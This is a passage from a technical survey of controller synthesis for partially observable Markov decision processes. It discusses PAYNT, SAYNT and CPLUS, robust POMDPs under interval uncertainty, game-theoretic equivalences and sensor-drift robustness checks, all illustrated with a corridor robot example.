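Thirteen analyses thus prove that no deterministic one-node controller reaches 0.85.

PAYNT can also use one failed controller to rule out others. It looks for a small part of the induced chain that keeps the probability below the threshold even if all states outside that part get the highest value the family allows. Every controller in the family that makes the same choices in that part also fails. For example, if the failed controller sends the robot into the left corridor at once, its reactions to reports don't matter, so this failure rules out nine of the 27 controllers.

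When no controller of a given size is good enough, PAYNT adds memory, but only at observations where the choices conflict. The robot sees "no report yet" only once, so memory doesn't help there. Keeping a single node for that observation reduces the number of three-node controllers from 387 million to under five million.

On the 17-state grid-avoid model without slipping, PAYNT found a controller with value 0.93 in under a second, while Storm took 14 seconds to reach the same value. On the drone model 4-2, PAYNT reached 0.97 after 611 seconds by adding two nodes, while Storm had reached 0.92 after 1,902 seconds. PAYNT does poorly on models with many observations. On the Rocks benchmark, which has 1,645 observations, its best cost was 42, compared with 20 for Storm.

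These results come mostly from settings that give up completeness for speed. PAYNT's default search keeps only controllers that resemble the MDP's best policy, and it removes controllers that seem to differ from others only in their node names. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that either shortcut can discard the best controller. On the smaller refuelling model, the default search stopped at a value of 0.63, while a search of two-node controllers without the memory heuristic reached 0.67.

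The 2023 comparison in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* tested PAYNT on grid-avoid with a slipping probability of 0.1, fixing the number of controller nodes in advance. A little memory improved the controller greatly, but further nodes helped much less and the running time rose steeply. PAYNT timed out for every size above five nodes.

### Letting belief exploration narrow the search

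PAYNT can supply the frontier policy for Storm's belief exploration, as the previous section described. SAYNT, which alternates between the two tools, also uses Storm's policy to guide PAYNT's search. PAYNT first searches only the controllers that use the actions that Storm's policy takes at each observation.

For the robot, Storm's policy always scans when there is no report yet. After a report of "left", it either scans again or enters the right corridor. Limiting PAYNT to these actions reduces the number of three-node controllers from 387 million to about 1.3 million. The policy takes two different actions after each report, so each report needs at least two nodes. The restriction may exclude the best controller, so SAYNT searches the full family afterwards.

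Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate the gain from guiding PAYNT with Storm's policy on a POMDP with only nine reachable beliefs, whose best controller has three nodes. PAYNT alone had to cover about 20 billion candidates. It found the best controller after 105 model-checking runs and needed another 440 to prove that no three-node controller was better. With this guidance, it found the controller after 23 runs.

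On a refuelling model with 6,834 states, PAYNT alone reached 0.02 within 15 minutes and Storm alone 0.15, but SAYNT reached 0.24. The upper bound for this model is 0.99, so it is unknown how close 0.24 is to the optimum.

SAYNT returns both a large controller built from the beliefs and a small one from PAYNT. On the Query benchmark, the large one earns an expected reward of 511 and needs about 7,700 table entries. The small one earns 509 with 26 entries, few enough for an engineer to read.

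The number of nodes a controller needs also depends on how its memory is defined. In the definition above, the next node depends on the observation before the action. If it may also depend on the observation after the action, a controller with only two nodes ("scan" and "enter") can have the robot enter when two successive reports agree. This succeeds with probability 0.907, compared with 0.870 for the best two-node controller of the simpler kind. However, the richer kind includes more controllers, and searching them generally slows PAYNT down considerably.

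### Learning a controller from a planner

PAYNT has difficulty finding large controllers because it must first rule out all the smaller ones. Automata learning avoids this by building the controller from examples of good behaviour. The classic algorithm, Angluin's L* from 1987, reconstructs an unknown finite automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the unknown automaton accepts a particular word. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and returns a counterexample if it is not.

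Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, learned controllers from policies that Storm had already computed. More than 80% of these controllers had fewer than ten nodes, and one with 12 nodes replaced a chain of 4,517 states. Storm's policy has gaps where its exploration stopped, and filling them by analogy with the rest of the controller sometimes improved the result. On the refuelling model of size 20, the value rose from 0.14 to 0.23 with three or four nodes. On a slippery grid, one way of filling the gaps lowered the value from 0.75 to 0.67. The equivalence query compares the controller only with Storm's policy, so the controller still needs a separate check against the specification.

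*Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, published in May 2026, presents CPLUS, a method that uses the specification during learning and needs no complete policy at the start. The planner DESPOT answers the membership queries. Given a history, it simulates a sample of possible futures and returns the action that looks best. Storm answers the equivalence queries by checking the proposed controller against the threshold.

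Suppose the planner is a little too cautious with the corridor robot and waits for a lead of three reports. The procedure then runs like this:

1. CPLUS compares histories by what the planner does after the next report. After no report, and after one, it always scans. The histories look alike, so CPLUS merges them into one node, and the proposed controller scans forever.
2. Storm computes that this controller never reaches the goal and returns a set of failing paths. One contains three reports of "left" in a row. At that point the planner would enter the right corridor, so CPLUS has found a disagreement.
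3. It adds the continuation that exposed the disagreement to its table. Histories with different leads for "left" now separate, but the new controller still never enters the left corridor. Storm rejects it too.
4. A path with three reports of "right" separates the remaining histories. The controller now has a node for each lead from two on one side to two on the other, and Storm confirms a probability of 0.914.

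Counterexamples to a requirement to reach a goal can involve infinite paths, so CPLUS imposes a deadline, which turns the task into avoiding failure within a fixed number of steps. A controller that meets the threshold with the deadline also meets it without the deadline.

Any controller that CPLUS returns is correct, because Storm has checked it. CPLUS is also relatively complete, meaning that it terminates and returns a controller if the planner's answers follow some finite-state policy that meets the threshold with a small margin. Without such a planner, it may report failure or run forever. The planner optimises a discounted reward, and the margin has to cover the resulting error, so a badly chosen discount can make the search fail. The experiments used DESPOT's default discount of 0.95 without measuring that error.

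In the benchmarks, each tool had ten minutes:

- **A long corridor.** The robot must move right 50 times and then down. CPLUS found a controller with 53 nodes in 139 seconds, whereas PAYNT found none.
- **A missing card.** The player draws from a deck of five with one card removed and must guess which. With a threshold of 0.5, CPLUS needed 45 seconds and 118 nodes. With Storm's policy in place of DESPOT, it needed 16 seconds and 47 nodes. PAYNT again found none.
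- **Random grids.** One node was usually enough, and PAYNT found it in about a hundredth of a second or less. On the largest grids, CPLUS met the threshold of 0.5 in none of five instances and PAYNT in four. Storm guaranteed nothing even after exploring millions of beliefs, because it had no safe policy for the beliefs at its frontier.

The first two examples show more of an advantage over PAYNT than over Storm, which solved the corridor in a second and reached 0.85 on the card game in eight seconds. On these examples, CPLUS's advantage over Storm is that its controller needs no belief table. CPLUS slows down as the number of observations grows, since each observation adds a row to its table for every node.

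### What a failed search leaves open

A complete search by PAYNT gives a proof only for controllers of the size and type searched. For example, no deterministic one-node controller gets the robot to 0.85, but one with two nodes does. Randomised controllers may also succeed where deterministic ones of the same size fail. In the grid world with two cells that look alike, a robot without memory has a chance of reaching the goal safely only if it picks its direction there at random. A timeout, or an empty result from an incomplete search, proves nothing. When CPLUS reports failure, it has found no point on the failing paths where the planner would have acted differently. That result applies only to the planner, and a better policy may still exist.

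Failing to find a controller that meets the threshold, even at ever larger sizes, does not prove that none exists. With a threshold of 0.92, the robot's search would never end, but the upper bound of 0.919 from belief exploration is enough to show that no controller meets it.

If a suitable policy exists, a complete search through all controller sizes eventually finds a controller for many specifications. This is true for reaching a goal, where policies with a deadline suffice, and *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* states the same for avoiding a crash forever. Its proof relies on a false lemma, that every run that stays safe reaches a belief from which safety is certain. Suppose a robot must drive through one of two corridors on every trip. One is always safe and the other wrecks the robot half the time, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If it always goes left, it stays safe forever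 with probability 1/2, but it never becomes certain that the left corridor is safe. The theorem still holds, because on safe runs the remaining risk shrinks towards zero. Once the risk is small enough, the controller can ignore the unlikely states and switch to a finite-memory policy that is certainly safe for the others.

For requirements on infinite behaviour, even an unlimited search over finite-state controllers can miss a solution. It would miss one for the repeating robot, because every successful policy needs infinite memory.

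## What robustness means when the state is hidden

A controller that meets its specification on one exact POMDP may fail in practice if the scanner is slightly worse than the trials suggested. A robust POMDP allows for this by replacing the transition function P with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition functions, as an interval MDP does for visible states. Nature again picks from the set, and the robust value of a specification φ is the highest probability that a policy can guarantee:

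$$\sup_{\pi}\; \inf_{\theta}\; \Pr{}^{\pi,\theta}(\varphi)$$

Here π ranges over policies that see only observations, and θ ranges over nature's policies, which pick transition functions from 𝒫 as the system runs. The definition also covers sensors of uncertain accuracy, because *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual conversion, which makes the sensor reading part of the state, still works when the probabilities are uncertain.

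Suppose trials establish only that the corridor robot's scanner is correct with probability between 0.80 and 0.90, while the 0.02 risk is exact. If the robot waits for one side to lead, lower accuracy at any scan reduces its chance of reaching the goal, so the worst case is 0.80 at every scan. At that accuracy, the best policy waits for a lead of three and reaches the goal with probability 0.894, which is the robust value. Waiting for a lead of two is best at an accuracy of 0.85, but it guarantees a probability of only 0.887 over the whole interval.

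In many models, no single pick by nature is worst everywhere. The robust value then also depends on whether nature picks once or at every step, what it observes, whether it moves before or after the policy's action, and whether its picks for different states and actions are independent.

### Picking once or at every step

Under static uncertainty, nature picks one transition function at the start and keeps it, while under dynamic uncertainty it may pick a new one at every step. Bovy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a delivery drone. A dented rotor blade causes an unknown but constant drift, which is static uncertainty, whereas changing wind is dynamic uncertainty. Some cases fall in between. A city might try several positions for the monitors in its no-fly zones before settling on one, so the probability of detection varies at first and then stays fixed.

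As with interval MDPs, the distinction does not matter for objectives without a deadline when the state is visible and the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. A memoryless optimal policy behaves the same way whenever the system returns to a state, so nature gains nothing by changing its pick. When the state is hidden, good policies use memory, so what they do in a state depends on earlier observations. If nature knows these observations too, it can gain by varying its pick.

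To prove this, Bovy and colleagues use an example with two uncertain probabilities, p and q, each between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent first receives one of two equally likely signals, which nature also sees. After a clear signal, q governs the next step. After a murky one, p governs it with probability 0.9 and q with probability 0.1, and the agent cannot tell which. The agent then chooses action a or b without seeing the result of that step.

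| Governing probability | Result of the step | Reward for a | Reward for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | first outcome, probability p | 200 | 0 |
| p | second outcome, probability 1 − p | 0 | 100 |
| q | first outcome, probability q | 0 | 200 |
| q | second outcome, probability 1 − q | 100 | 0 |

Under static uncertainty, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 66⅔ by choosing a with probability 1/3 after a murky signal and 7/10 after a clear one. If q falls, the agent then loses exactly as much expected reward after murky signals as it gains after clear ones, so nature cannot reduce the total by changing q. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature can set q to 0.1 after a murky signal and 1/3 after a clear one, and the best guarantee falls to 65½. The uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, so the gap between the two guarantees arises only because the state is hidden.

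In a larger version of the example, the value is 74.0 if nature fixes both probabilities at the start, 71.9 if each probability becomes fixed once it may have influenced a step, and 70.8 if nature never has to fix them.

A guarantee against dynamic uncertainty also holds under static uncertainty, because nature can make the same choice at every step. The converse is not always true, so it matters which kind a method assumes. Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier methods and found that four assume dynamic uncertainty and two assume static uncertainty. One of the four is by Saghafian, who defines the problem with a single unknown model but solves it as if nature could choose again at every step.

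### What nature observes

Nature may see the full state, the same observations as the policy, or something else. Suppose sunlight falls on the robot's scanner from the left or the right, and nature chooses the side before each scan. With light from the left, the scanner is correct with probability 0.90 if the left corridor is blocked and 0.80 if the right one is. Light from the right swaps these accuracies. The policy scans once and enters the corridor reported open. If nature sees the obstacle, it can choose the light that lowers the accuracy to 0.80, and the policy succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784. If nature does not see the obstacle, the average accuracy is 0.85 whichever side it chooses, and the policy succeeds with probability 0.833.

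A robust POMDP is one-sided if only the policy has a restricted view and two-sided if nature has one too. The one-sided version is the cautious choice, because extra information cannot make nature weaker.

Rectangularity removes much of the difference. If nature picks a separate accuracy for each state, it can set 0.80 for both "left blocked" and "right blocked", and the actual state determines which pick applies. The policy then succeeds with probability 0.784 even if nature cannot see the obstacle. But without seeing the state, nature has no record of which states the system has visited, which could have helped it make later picks.

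### Moving before or after the action

In another example from Bovy and colleagues, the state is visible and the agent chooses once between two actions. Action a earns 300 with probability p, and action b earns 300 with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action before picking p, it sets p to 0.1 against a and to 0.9 against b, so the agent's expected reward is 30. If nature picks first, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent can guarantee an expected 150 by tossing a coin.

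The order matters here because both actions depend on the same p. If each action had its own probability, nature could choose a bad one for each in advance, and the value would be 30 in either order. For the same reason, the order makes no difference in any (s,a)-rectangular model with dynamic uncertainty, whether or not the state is hidden. A set is s-rectangular if it allows links between actions in the same state but not between states. Suilen and colleagues note that work on such sets usually assumes, often implicitly, that nature cannot see the latest action. An optimal policy may then have to randomise, as in the coin toss.

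In either order, nature knows the agent's policy, because the infimum in the definition comes after the supremum. It does not know the outcomes of the policy's random choices in advance. Bovy and colleagues proved that, with a finite horizon, swapping the supremum and infimum does not change the value, so the agent loses nothing by revealing its policy. They left open whether this also holds for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon.

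### Independent or linked picks

Suppose a technician may have swapped the scanner's output wires, so that the scanner is correct with probability either 0.85 or 0.15. Before the mission, the robot can safely scan a test wall at a known position any number of times. The table gives the robust value in four cases.

| Nature's picks | Picks once | Picks at every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Same wiring in every state | 0.919 | 0.5 |
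| Wiring chosen separately for each state | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If nature picks one wiring for the whole run, the robot can learn which one by scanning the test wall and interpret the reports to match. With enough test scans, its probability of success can get arbitrarily close to the 0.919 it could achieve if it knew the wiring. If nature can pick again at every scan, it can choose between the wirings with equal probability each time, so the reports carry no information.

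In the bottom row, nature can leave the wires alone when the left corridor is blocked and swap them when the right one is. The scanner then reports "left" 85% of the time in both cases, so its reports are useless and the test wall doesn't help, even though nature picks only once. A rectangular set thus gives a valid guarantee for the technician's mistake, but no better a guarantee than guessing does.

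### A finite list of models

A hidden-model POMDP keeps such links by listing the possible models explicitly. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a finite family of POMDPs M₁, …, Mₙ with the same states, actions and observations but possibly different transition and reward functions. One of them is the true model, and the policy does not know which. The robust value of a policy is its lowest value on any model in the list:

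$$\mathcal{J}^{\pi} = \min_{i} V_i^{\pi}$$

The swapped-wires example has two possible models. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) describes this kind of discrete uncertainty as inherently non-rectangular, because choosing a model in one state fixes the choice in all the others.

An interval set covers every probability within its bounds but drops the links between the probabilities for different states and actions, and under dynamic uncertainty also the links between one step and the next. A list keeps these links but covers only the models on it. For example, a list of the two wirings leaves out a loose wire that makes the scanner's reports completely random. In that case, the policy that does well for both wirings would eventually see a lead of two by chance and enter a corridor. It would succeed with probability only 0.46, which is worse than guessing at once because each extra scan adds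 risk.

A hidden-model POMDP can also be written as an ordinary POMDP whose state includes the model's identity, which is hidden and never changes. This requires a prior probability for each model. Any prior that gives each model a positive probability is enough to decide whether some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1 on every model. For a threshold such as 0.85, the prior matters, and the robust value is the best achievable probability under the worst prior.

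In the robot example, we can replace the 50–50 starting belief about the obstacle with two models, one with the left corridor blocked and one with the right. Waiting for a lead of two still succeeds with probability 0.919 in each model. No policy can do better in both, because it would then also beat 0.919, the optimum, under the 50–50 prior. The robust value is therefore 0.919.

The best controller for a list of models may need to randomise. Without a scanner, a robot that always enters the same corridor fails on one of the two models, so its robust value is 0. Choosing the corridor by tossing a coin guarantees 0.5. Hudák and colleagues therefore search for randomised controllers. They also note that finding the best robust value is undecidable in general, as it is for a single POMDP.

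If the policy can see the state but not which model it is acting in, the problem is a multi-environment MDP. Suilen and colleagues report that deciding whether a policy can satisfy a parity objective with probability 1 in these MDPs is PSPACE-complete, which means it can be done with a polynomial amount of memory. The same question is undecidable for POMDPs, so hiding only a fixed choice between models is much easier to handle than hiding the state.

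### Robust POMDPs as games

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) has two players with opposite goals, each seeing only its own observations. Bovy and colleagues translated robust POMDPs into POSGs for reward objectives. In August 2026, Latha and colleagues proved that the two models are equivalent for every ω-regular objective, with a translation in each direction.

Their result assumes that the uncertainty is dynamic, that nature moves after the policy, and that the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and polytopic. Polytopic means that, for each state and action, the set consists of all weighted averages of finitely many distributions, called its vertices. For the robot's scan, accuracies between 0.80 and 0.90 give two vertices. If the left corridor is blocked, the report "left" has probability 0.784 at one vertex and 0.882 at the other. At both vertices, the risk has probability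 0.02 and the report "right" has the rest.

Turning a robust POMDP into a game takes three steps:

1. The policy becomes the first player, with the original states, actions and observations.
2. For each state s and action a, the game gains a state (s,a) that belongs to nature. Choosing a in s leads there with certainty.
3. In (s,a), nature's actions are the vertices, and the one it chooses determines the probabilities of the next state. By choosing at random, nature can produce any distribution in the set.

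For the robot, a scan with the left corridor blocked leads to a nature state with two actions, one for each accuracy.

Robust POMDPs differ from ordinary POSGs when nature's view is also restricted. In a robust POMDP, nature picks a distribution for every state at once, so its pick can differ between states that look alike to it. In an ordinary POSG, a player must act the same way in such states. Latha and colleagues therefore add a chain of stages to the game, in which nature declares its choice for each of these states in turn. Only the declaration for the actual state takes effect. Every chain has the same length, so the policy gets no information from the number of stages.

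The reverse translation, from a game to a robust POMDP, is harder because nature observes less in a robust POMDP. In a game where the players alternate, nature receives a new observation between the policy's move and its own response, but in a robust POMDP it responds without one. Latha and colleagues solve this by inserting a dummy state before each nature state. The policy has only one action there, and both players receive copies of the observations they would have had in the nature state. The nature state can then be removed, and its possible moves become the vertices of the uncertainty set for the dummy state's single action. All other actions keep exact probabilities.

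Both translations preserve the value and the answers to the sure, almost-sure, limit-sure and threshold satisfaction questions. They are polynomial only if the input lists every vertex. Interval sets can have very many vertices. The uncertain six-sided die in Orchard has 20, and a 20-sided die with equally tight intervals around 1/20 would have 184,756. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) covers the corresponding equivalence for rewards, also under dynamic uncertainty.

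### What the equivalence makes decidable

Because the translations work in both directions, known algorithms and hardness results for games carry over to robust POMDPs. The table shows Latha and colleagues' results when the state is hidden from the policy. "Avoid" means never entering a bad state.

| Question | Objective | Nature sees the state | Nature's view is restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | all ω-regular objectives | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
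| Almost-sure | avoid | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost-sure | reach, Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | open |
| Almost-sure | coBüchi, general ω-regular | undecidable | undecidable |
| Limit-sure | avoid | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Limit-sure | reach, Büchi, coBüchi, general ω-regular | undecidable | undecidable |
| Threshold | all of the above | undecidable | undecidable |

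If both the policy and nature see the state, all these problems are decidable. The sure, almost-sure and limit-sure questions can be decided in linear time for avoid and reach objectives, and in quadratic time for Büchi and coBüchi objectives. General ω-regular objectives and all threshold questions are in NP ∩ coNP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs.

When nature can observe the state, uncertainty in the probabilities does not raise the complexity class of almost-sure reachability and Büchi problems, which are already EXPTIME-complete for POMDPs with exactly known probabilities. An algorithm can therefore decide, for example, whether a robot whose scanner sometimes produces a clear image has a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1 for every chance of a clear image between 0.5% and 2%.

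The two questions in the open cell, reach and Büchi, both correspond to a well-known open problem about games in which both players have a restricted view. They also depend on the definition of the players' histories, which contain only observations, so a policy that picks an action at random does not remember which one it took unless an observation reveals it.

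## Checking a fixed controller against uncertain probabilities

No algorithm can decide in general whether a robust POMDP has a policy that meets a given threshold. Checking one given finite-state controller is much easier, because only the uncertain probabilities can still vary. The check gives a guaranteed probability of satisfying the specification, though it can be lower than the true worst case.

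### The interval product chain

With exact probabilities, a controller and a POMDP combine into a Markov chain on pairs (s, n) of a system state and a memory node. With intervals, the same construction gives an interval Markov chain, which is an interval MDP with one action per state. If the controller takes action a in (s, n) and moves to node n′, the step to (s′, n′) inherits the bounds of the POMDP:

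$$\check P(s,a,s') \;\le\; P^F(s,n)(s',n') \;\le\; \hat P(s,a,s')$$

Robust value iteration then finds the worst case by minimizing over the allowed transition probabilities, without maximizing over actions because the controller is fixed. PRISM accepts interval chains directly. Its query `Pmin=? [F goal]` returns the lowest probability of reaching the goal that the intervals allow, and `Pmax=?` returns the highest. Both also work for LTL formulas.

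Suppose trials show only that the corridor robot's scanner is correct with probability between 0.75 and 0.90, while the 0.02 risk is exact. If the left corridor is blocked, a scan reports "left" with probability in [0.735, 0.882] and "right" with probability in [0.098, 0.245]. The robot uses the three-node controller, which waits until one corridor leads by two reports. Let v be its probability of success when the reports are level, c when the correct side leads by one, and w when the wrong side does. With accuracy p,

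- v = 0.98 × (p·c + (1 − p)·w)
- c = 0.98 × (p + (1 − p)·v)
- w = 0.98 × p·v

Nature may choose a different p in each equation. In all three, a correct report leads to a better position than a wrong one, so nature always picks 0.75. The solution is v = 0.844, c = 0.942 and w = 0.621. The controller reached the goal with probability 0.919 when the accuracy was exactly 0.85, but its worst-case probability of 0.844 violates P≥0.85 [¬crash U goal]. Its worst-case crash probability is 0.094, so it also violates P≤0.05 [F crash]. In the best case, with an accuracy of 0.90 throughout, it succeeds with probability 0.941.

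### Copies of one state

The state "left blocked, latest report left" occurs three times in the chain, once for each memory node, and nature can give each copy a different accuracy, whereas a real scanner with a fixed accuracy would have the same one in all three. Nature can also choose the same accuracy for every copy, so the computed probability is still a valid lower bound. Kraske and colleagues proved, for discounted rewards and for finite horizons, that nature gains nothing by remembering more of the history than the controller's current node. The bound is therefore exact if the accuracy can change during the mission and nature can see the node, but it may be too low if the accuracy is fixed.

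Letting the accuracy differ between copies does not change the result for the three-node controller, because the worst accuracy is 0.75 in every copy. It does change the result in the example of the technician who may have swapped the scanner's wires, if we assume the accuracy may lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85. The controller scans the test wall once, at no risk, and records in memory whether the report was right. It then scans the corridors once, trusting the second report if the first was right and reversing it otherwise. If the accuracy is the same value q for both scans, the controller can succeed only if both reports are right or both are wrong, and its success probability is 0.98 × (q² + (1 − q)²).

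| What nature may choose | Worst-case probability of success |
|---|---|
| One accuracy for the whole mission, either 0.15 or 0.85 | 0.730 |
| One accuracy for the whole mission, anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.490 |
| One accuracy at the test wall and another at the corridors | 0.250 |
| A separate accuracy for each state and memory node | 0.147 |

The last row shows the interval chain. Nature sets the accuracy at the corridors to 0.15 if the controller trusts the scanner and to 0.85 if it does not, so the second report misleads the robot 85% of the time. An engineer who knew that the wiring was fixed but relied on that number would reject a reasonable controller.

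Computing the exact figure for a fixed accuracy requires all the copies to share a single unknown, as in the parametric chains that Junges and colleagues used to search for controllers. For the three-node controller, this gives a formula that increases with p, so its minimum is again 0.844. Kraske and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this check with many unknowns unless P = NP.

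### Two readings of an interval chain

The uncertainty in an interval chain can also be static or dynamic. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the presence of Uncertainties*, call the static reading an uncertain Markov chain and the dynamic one an interval Markov decision process. (The latter is narrower than the interval MDPs of the earlier sections, because the system itself has no actions.)

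The two readings agree for a single reachability or until formula, but they can differ when a formula contains two or more P operators, even if neither is inside the other. Consider this formula for the three-node controller, with the accuracy between 0.75 and 0.90:

P≥0.85 [F goal] or P≥0.05 [F crash]

The formula is true in the static reading. Scans end at most about 6.6% of missions, so any chain that reaches the goal less than 85% of the time must crash in more than 8% of missions. The formula is false in the dynamic reading, where each P must hold against every choice nature can make, and nature can choose differently for each P. The first part fails at an accuracy of 0.75, where the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.844, and the second fails at 0.90, where it crashes with probability 0.012.

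Sen and colleagues proved that checking PCTL formulas under the static reading is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. Puggelli and colleagues later gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the dynamic reading. The static reading does not remove the looseness in the table above, because both readings treat (s, n) and (s, n′) as unrelated states. Even a chain that nature fixes at the start can therefore give them different accuracies.

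### How far a sensor may drift

Often nobody has an interval to begin with. Kraske and colleagues (April 2026) therefore turn the question round, and ask how far the sensor may deviate from its specification before a given controller becomes unacceptable. Let Z(o | a, s′) be the nominal probability of observation o when action a leads to state s′. For a radius δ, they consider every observation model Z′ with

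$$|Z'(o \mid a,s') - Z(o \mid a,s')| \le \delta$$

for all o, a and s′. An observation with nominal probability 0 must keep it, and one with positive probability may not fall below a small minimum, which some of the experiments set to 0. Given a permitted loss Δ, the algorithm returns the largest δ for which no such model lowers the controller's value by more than Δ. The value is an expected reward, either discounted or over a finite horizon. A reward of 1 at the goal and a generous deadline bring the robot's specification into this form.

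A larger δ only adds models, so the worst case can never improve as δ grows. The algorithm can thus search by bisection:

1. Start with the range from 0 to 1 for δ.
2. Test the midpoint by computing the controller's worst-case value over all models within that radius.
3. Keep the upper half of the range if the loss is acceptable and the lower half otherwise, and repeat until the range is narrower than a tolerance.

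For the robot, the permitted loss is 0.919 − 0.85 = 0.069. Radii of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 are too large, 0.0625 is acceptable, and the search converges to about 0.094. The three-node controller tolerates any scanner whose accuracy stays above about 0.756, so the bound of 0.75 was just too low.

Step 2 needs care when the model separates movement from sensing. Suppose a move leads to either of two cells with probability exactly 0.5, and the sensor then identifies the cell with accuracy between 0.75 and 0.90. Multiplying these numbers gives one interval for each pair of a cell and a report. Within these intervals, nature could give the first cell a total probability of only 0.425, even though the true value is exactly 0.5. Kraske and colleagues avoid this with a two-step interval chain, in which the system first moves with exact probabilities and the sensor then reports with uncertain ones.

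They solve the problem for both dynamic ("non-sticky") and static ("sticky") uncertainty, using terms adapted from Bovy and colleagues. In the non-sticky version, the two-step interval chain gives the answer in polynomial time. In the sticky version, Storm computes the worst case by parameter lifting, which can take exponential time. The non-sticky radius is never larger than the sticky one, so it is always safe to use.

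A small rover problem shows how guarantees can differ with and without the stickiness restriction. Sand in a corridor is passable if it is large and smooth or small and angular. The rover measures size and then texture, each correctly with probability 0.99, and takes a longer route if the sand seems impassable. Suppose the sand is large and angular, and δ is 0.1. The worst case for the rover is a "smooth" reading after it correctly measures "large", and an "angular" reading after it wrongly measures "small". A sticky nature must use the same texture probabilities in both cases, so the rover misjudges the sand with probability 0.196, compared with 0.207 without the restriction. The guaranteed value is 0.8521 with stickiness and 0.8466 without it, and the largest radius for a 10% loss is 0.1078 with stickiness and 0.1006 without it.

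The difference disappeared in the larger tests. On three standard benchmarks, Kraske and colleagues sampled at least 100,000 fixed sensor models at the edge of the non-sticky radius, and the worst of them caused as large a loss as the non-sticky analysis predicted. The two versions differ far more in running time. The table gives times for a permitted loss of 10% on the tiger problem and on RockSample, in which a rover on a grid looks for valuable rocks with a noisy sensor.

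| Problem | Controller nodes | States | States in two-step chain | Non-sticky time | Sticky time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 5×5 grid | 21 | 801 | 33,643 | 1.7 s | 121 s |
| RockSample, 7×7 grid | 30 | 6,273 | 376,381 | 351 s | 12,487 s |
| RockSample, 8×8 grid | 47 | 16,385 | 1,540,191 | 1,844 s | not reported |
| Tiger, horizon 5 | 16 | 12 | 385 | 0.006 s | 277 s |
| Tiger, horizon 6 | 26 | 14 | 729 | 0.013 s | out of memory |

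The sticky times include only the time spent in Storm. They also come from a 35-step evaluation, whereas the non-sticky RockSample runs had an infinite horizon, so the comparison is rough. The sticky method fails on the tiger problem, despite its small size, because ten unknown sensor probabilities matter at horizon 6, compared with only two in RockSample at any grid size.

The radii vary widely. On the 5×5 RockSample problem, every sensor probability can shift by 0.14 before the policy loses 5% of its value. On the infinite-horizon tiger problem, a shift of 0.003 causes the same loss, because the penalty for opening the wrong door is ten times the reward for opening the right one. Kraske and colleagues also compared two inspection policies for machine parts, one designed for a machine that is 99% accurate and one for a machine that is 90% accurate. Each policy let through about one faulty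 part in 100 on its own machine, so they would have looked equal in a test on the nominal models alone, but the second tolerated much more additional error.

### Comparing robust policies

A robust policy's score is its value under the allowed probabilities that are worst for it, so comparing two policies requires a separate minimisation over those probabilities for each. Simulating both policies on the nominal model, or on a few perturbed models, can rank them wrongly. Krale, Bovy and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs*, compute the score by solving an equivalent MDP. Sen and colleagues had already reduced interval Markov chains to an MDP whose actions are the extreme distributions that the intervals allow.

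Krale and colleagues also examine the test problems. For some robust POMDPs, a planner that considers only a limited set of nature's policies still finds an optimal policy, so success on them is weak evidence that a method handles nature in general. In the corridor robot problem, for example, the worst accuracy is always 0.75, so a planner for ordinary POMDPs finds the best robust policy by assuming that value. They built three benchmarks without this shortcut, and their experiments confirm that planners with a naive model of nature do not solve them.

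A controller's score also needs to be compared with the best achievable one. Two upper bounds, adapted from ordinary POMDPs, limit how far a policy can be from the best one, but how informative that limit is depends on the bound. For the robot, the value with a visible obstacle is 1, so the three-node controller, which guarantees 0.844, might be as much as 0.156 short of the optimum. The best guarantee of any policy is in fact 0.864, so the shortfall is only 0.020.

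### From trials to intervals

Sen and colleagues describe how to obtain the bounds when the probabilities come from observation. If m of n observed transitions from s go to s′, they recommend a confidence interval around m/n, for example at 99%, because the estimate alone is not statistically sound. Suppose the robot's scanner is right in 126 of 150 trials. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 99% interval of about [0.75, 0.90]. With 1,260 correct out of 1,500, the interval shrinks to [0.814, 0.863], and the same three-node controller now guarantees 0.897 and meets the threshold. When a controller narrowly fails, running more trials may take less work than redesigning it.

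The 99% confidence level means that if engineers repeated the whole set of trials many times, about 99% of the resulting intervals would contain the true accuracy. With that confidence, the robot reaches its goal in at least 84.4% of missions. Confidence that all the intervals are correct falls as a model includes more estimated probabilities. Two separate 99% intervals are both correct with at least 98% confidence. The simple way to be 99% confident that 1,000 intervals are all correct is to compute each at 99.999%, which makes every interval wider.

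Model checking proves the bound for every model in the set, but whether the physical robot matches one of them is an empirical question. In Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), Maris Galesloot, who works on controllers for hidden-model POMDPs, writes that worst-case performance is a guaranteed lower bound for the true model if the set contains it. Galesloot adds that the results so far come from simulated domains with discrete spaces. The sets of Kraske and colleagues keep zero probabilities at zero, so whatever their radius, they exclude a scanner that starts to return a kind of reading it never gave in trials.

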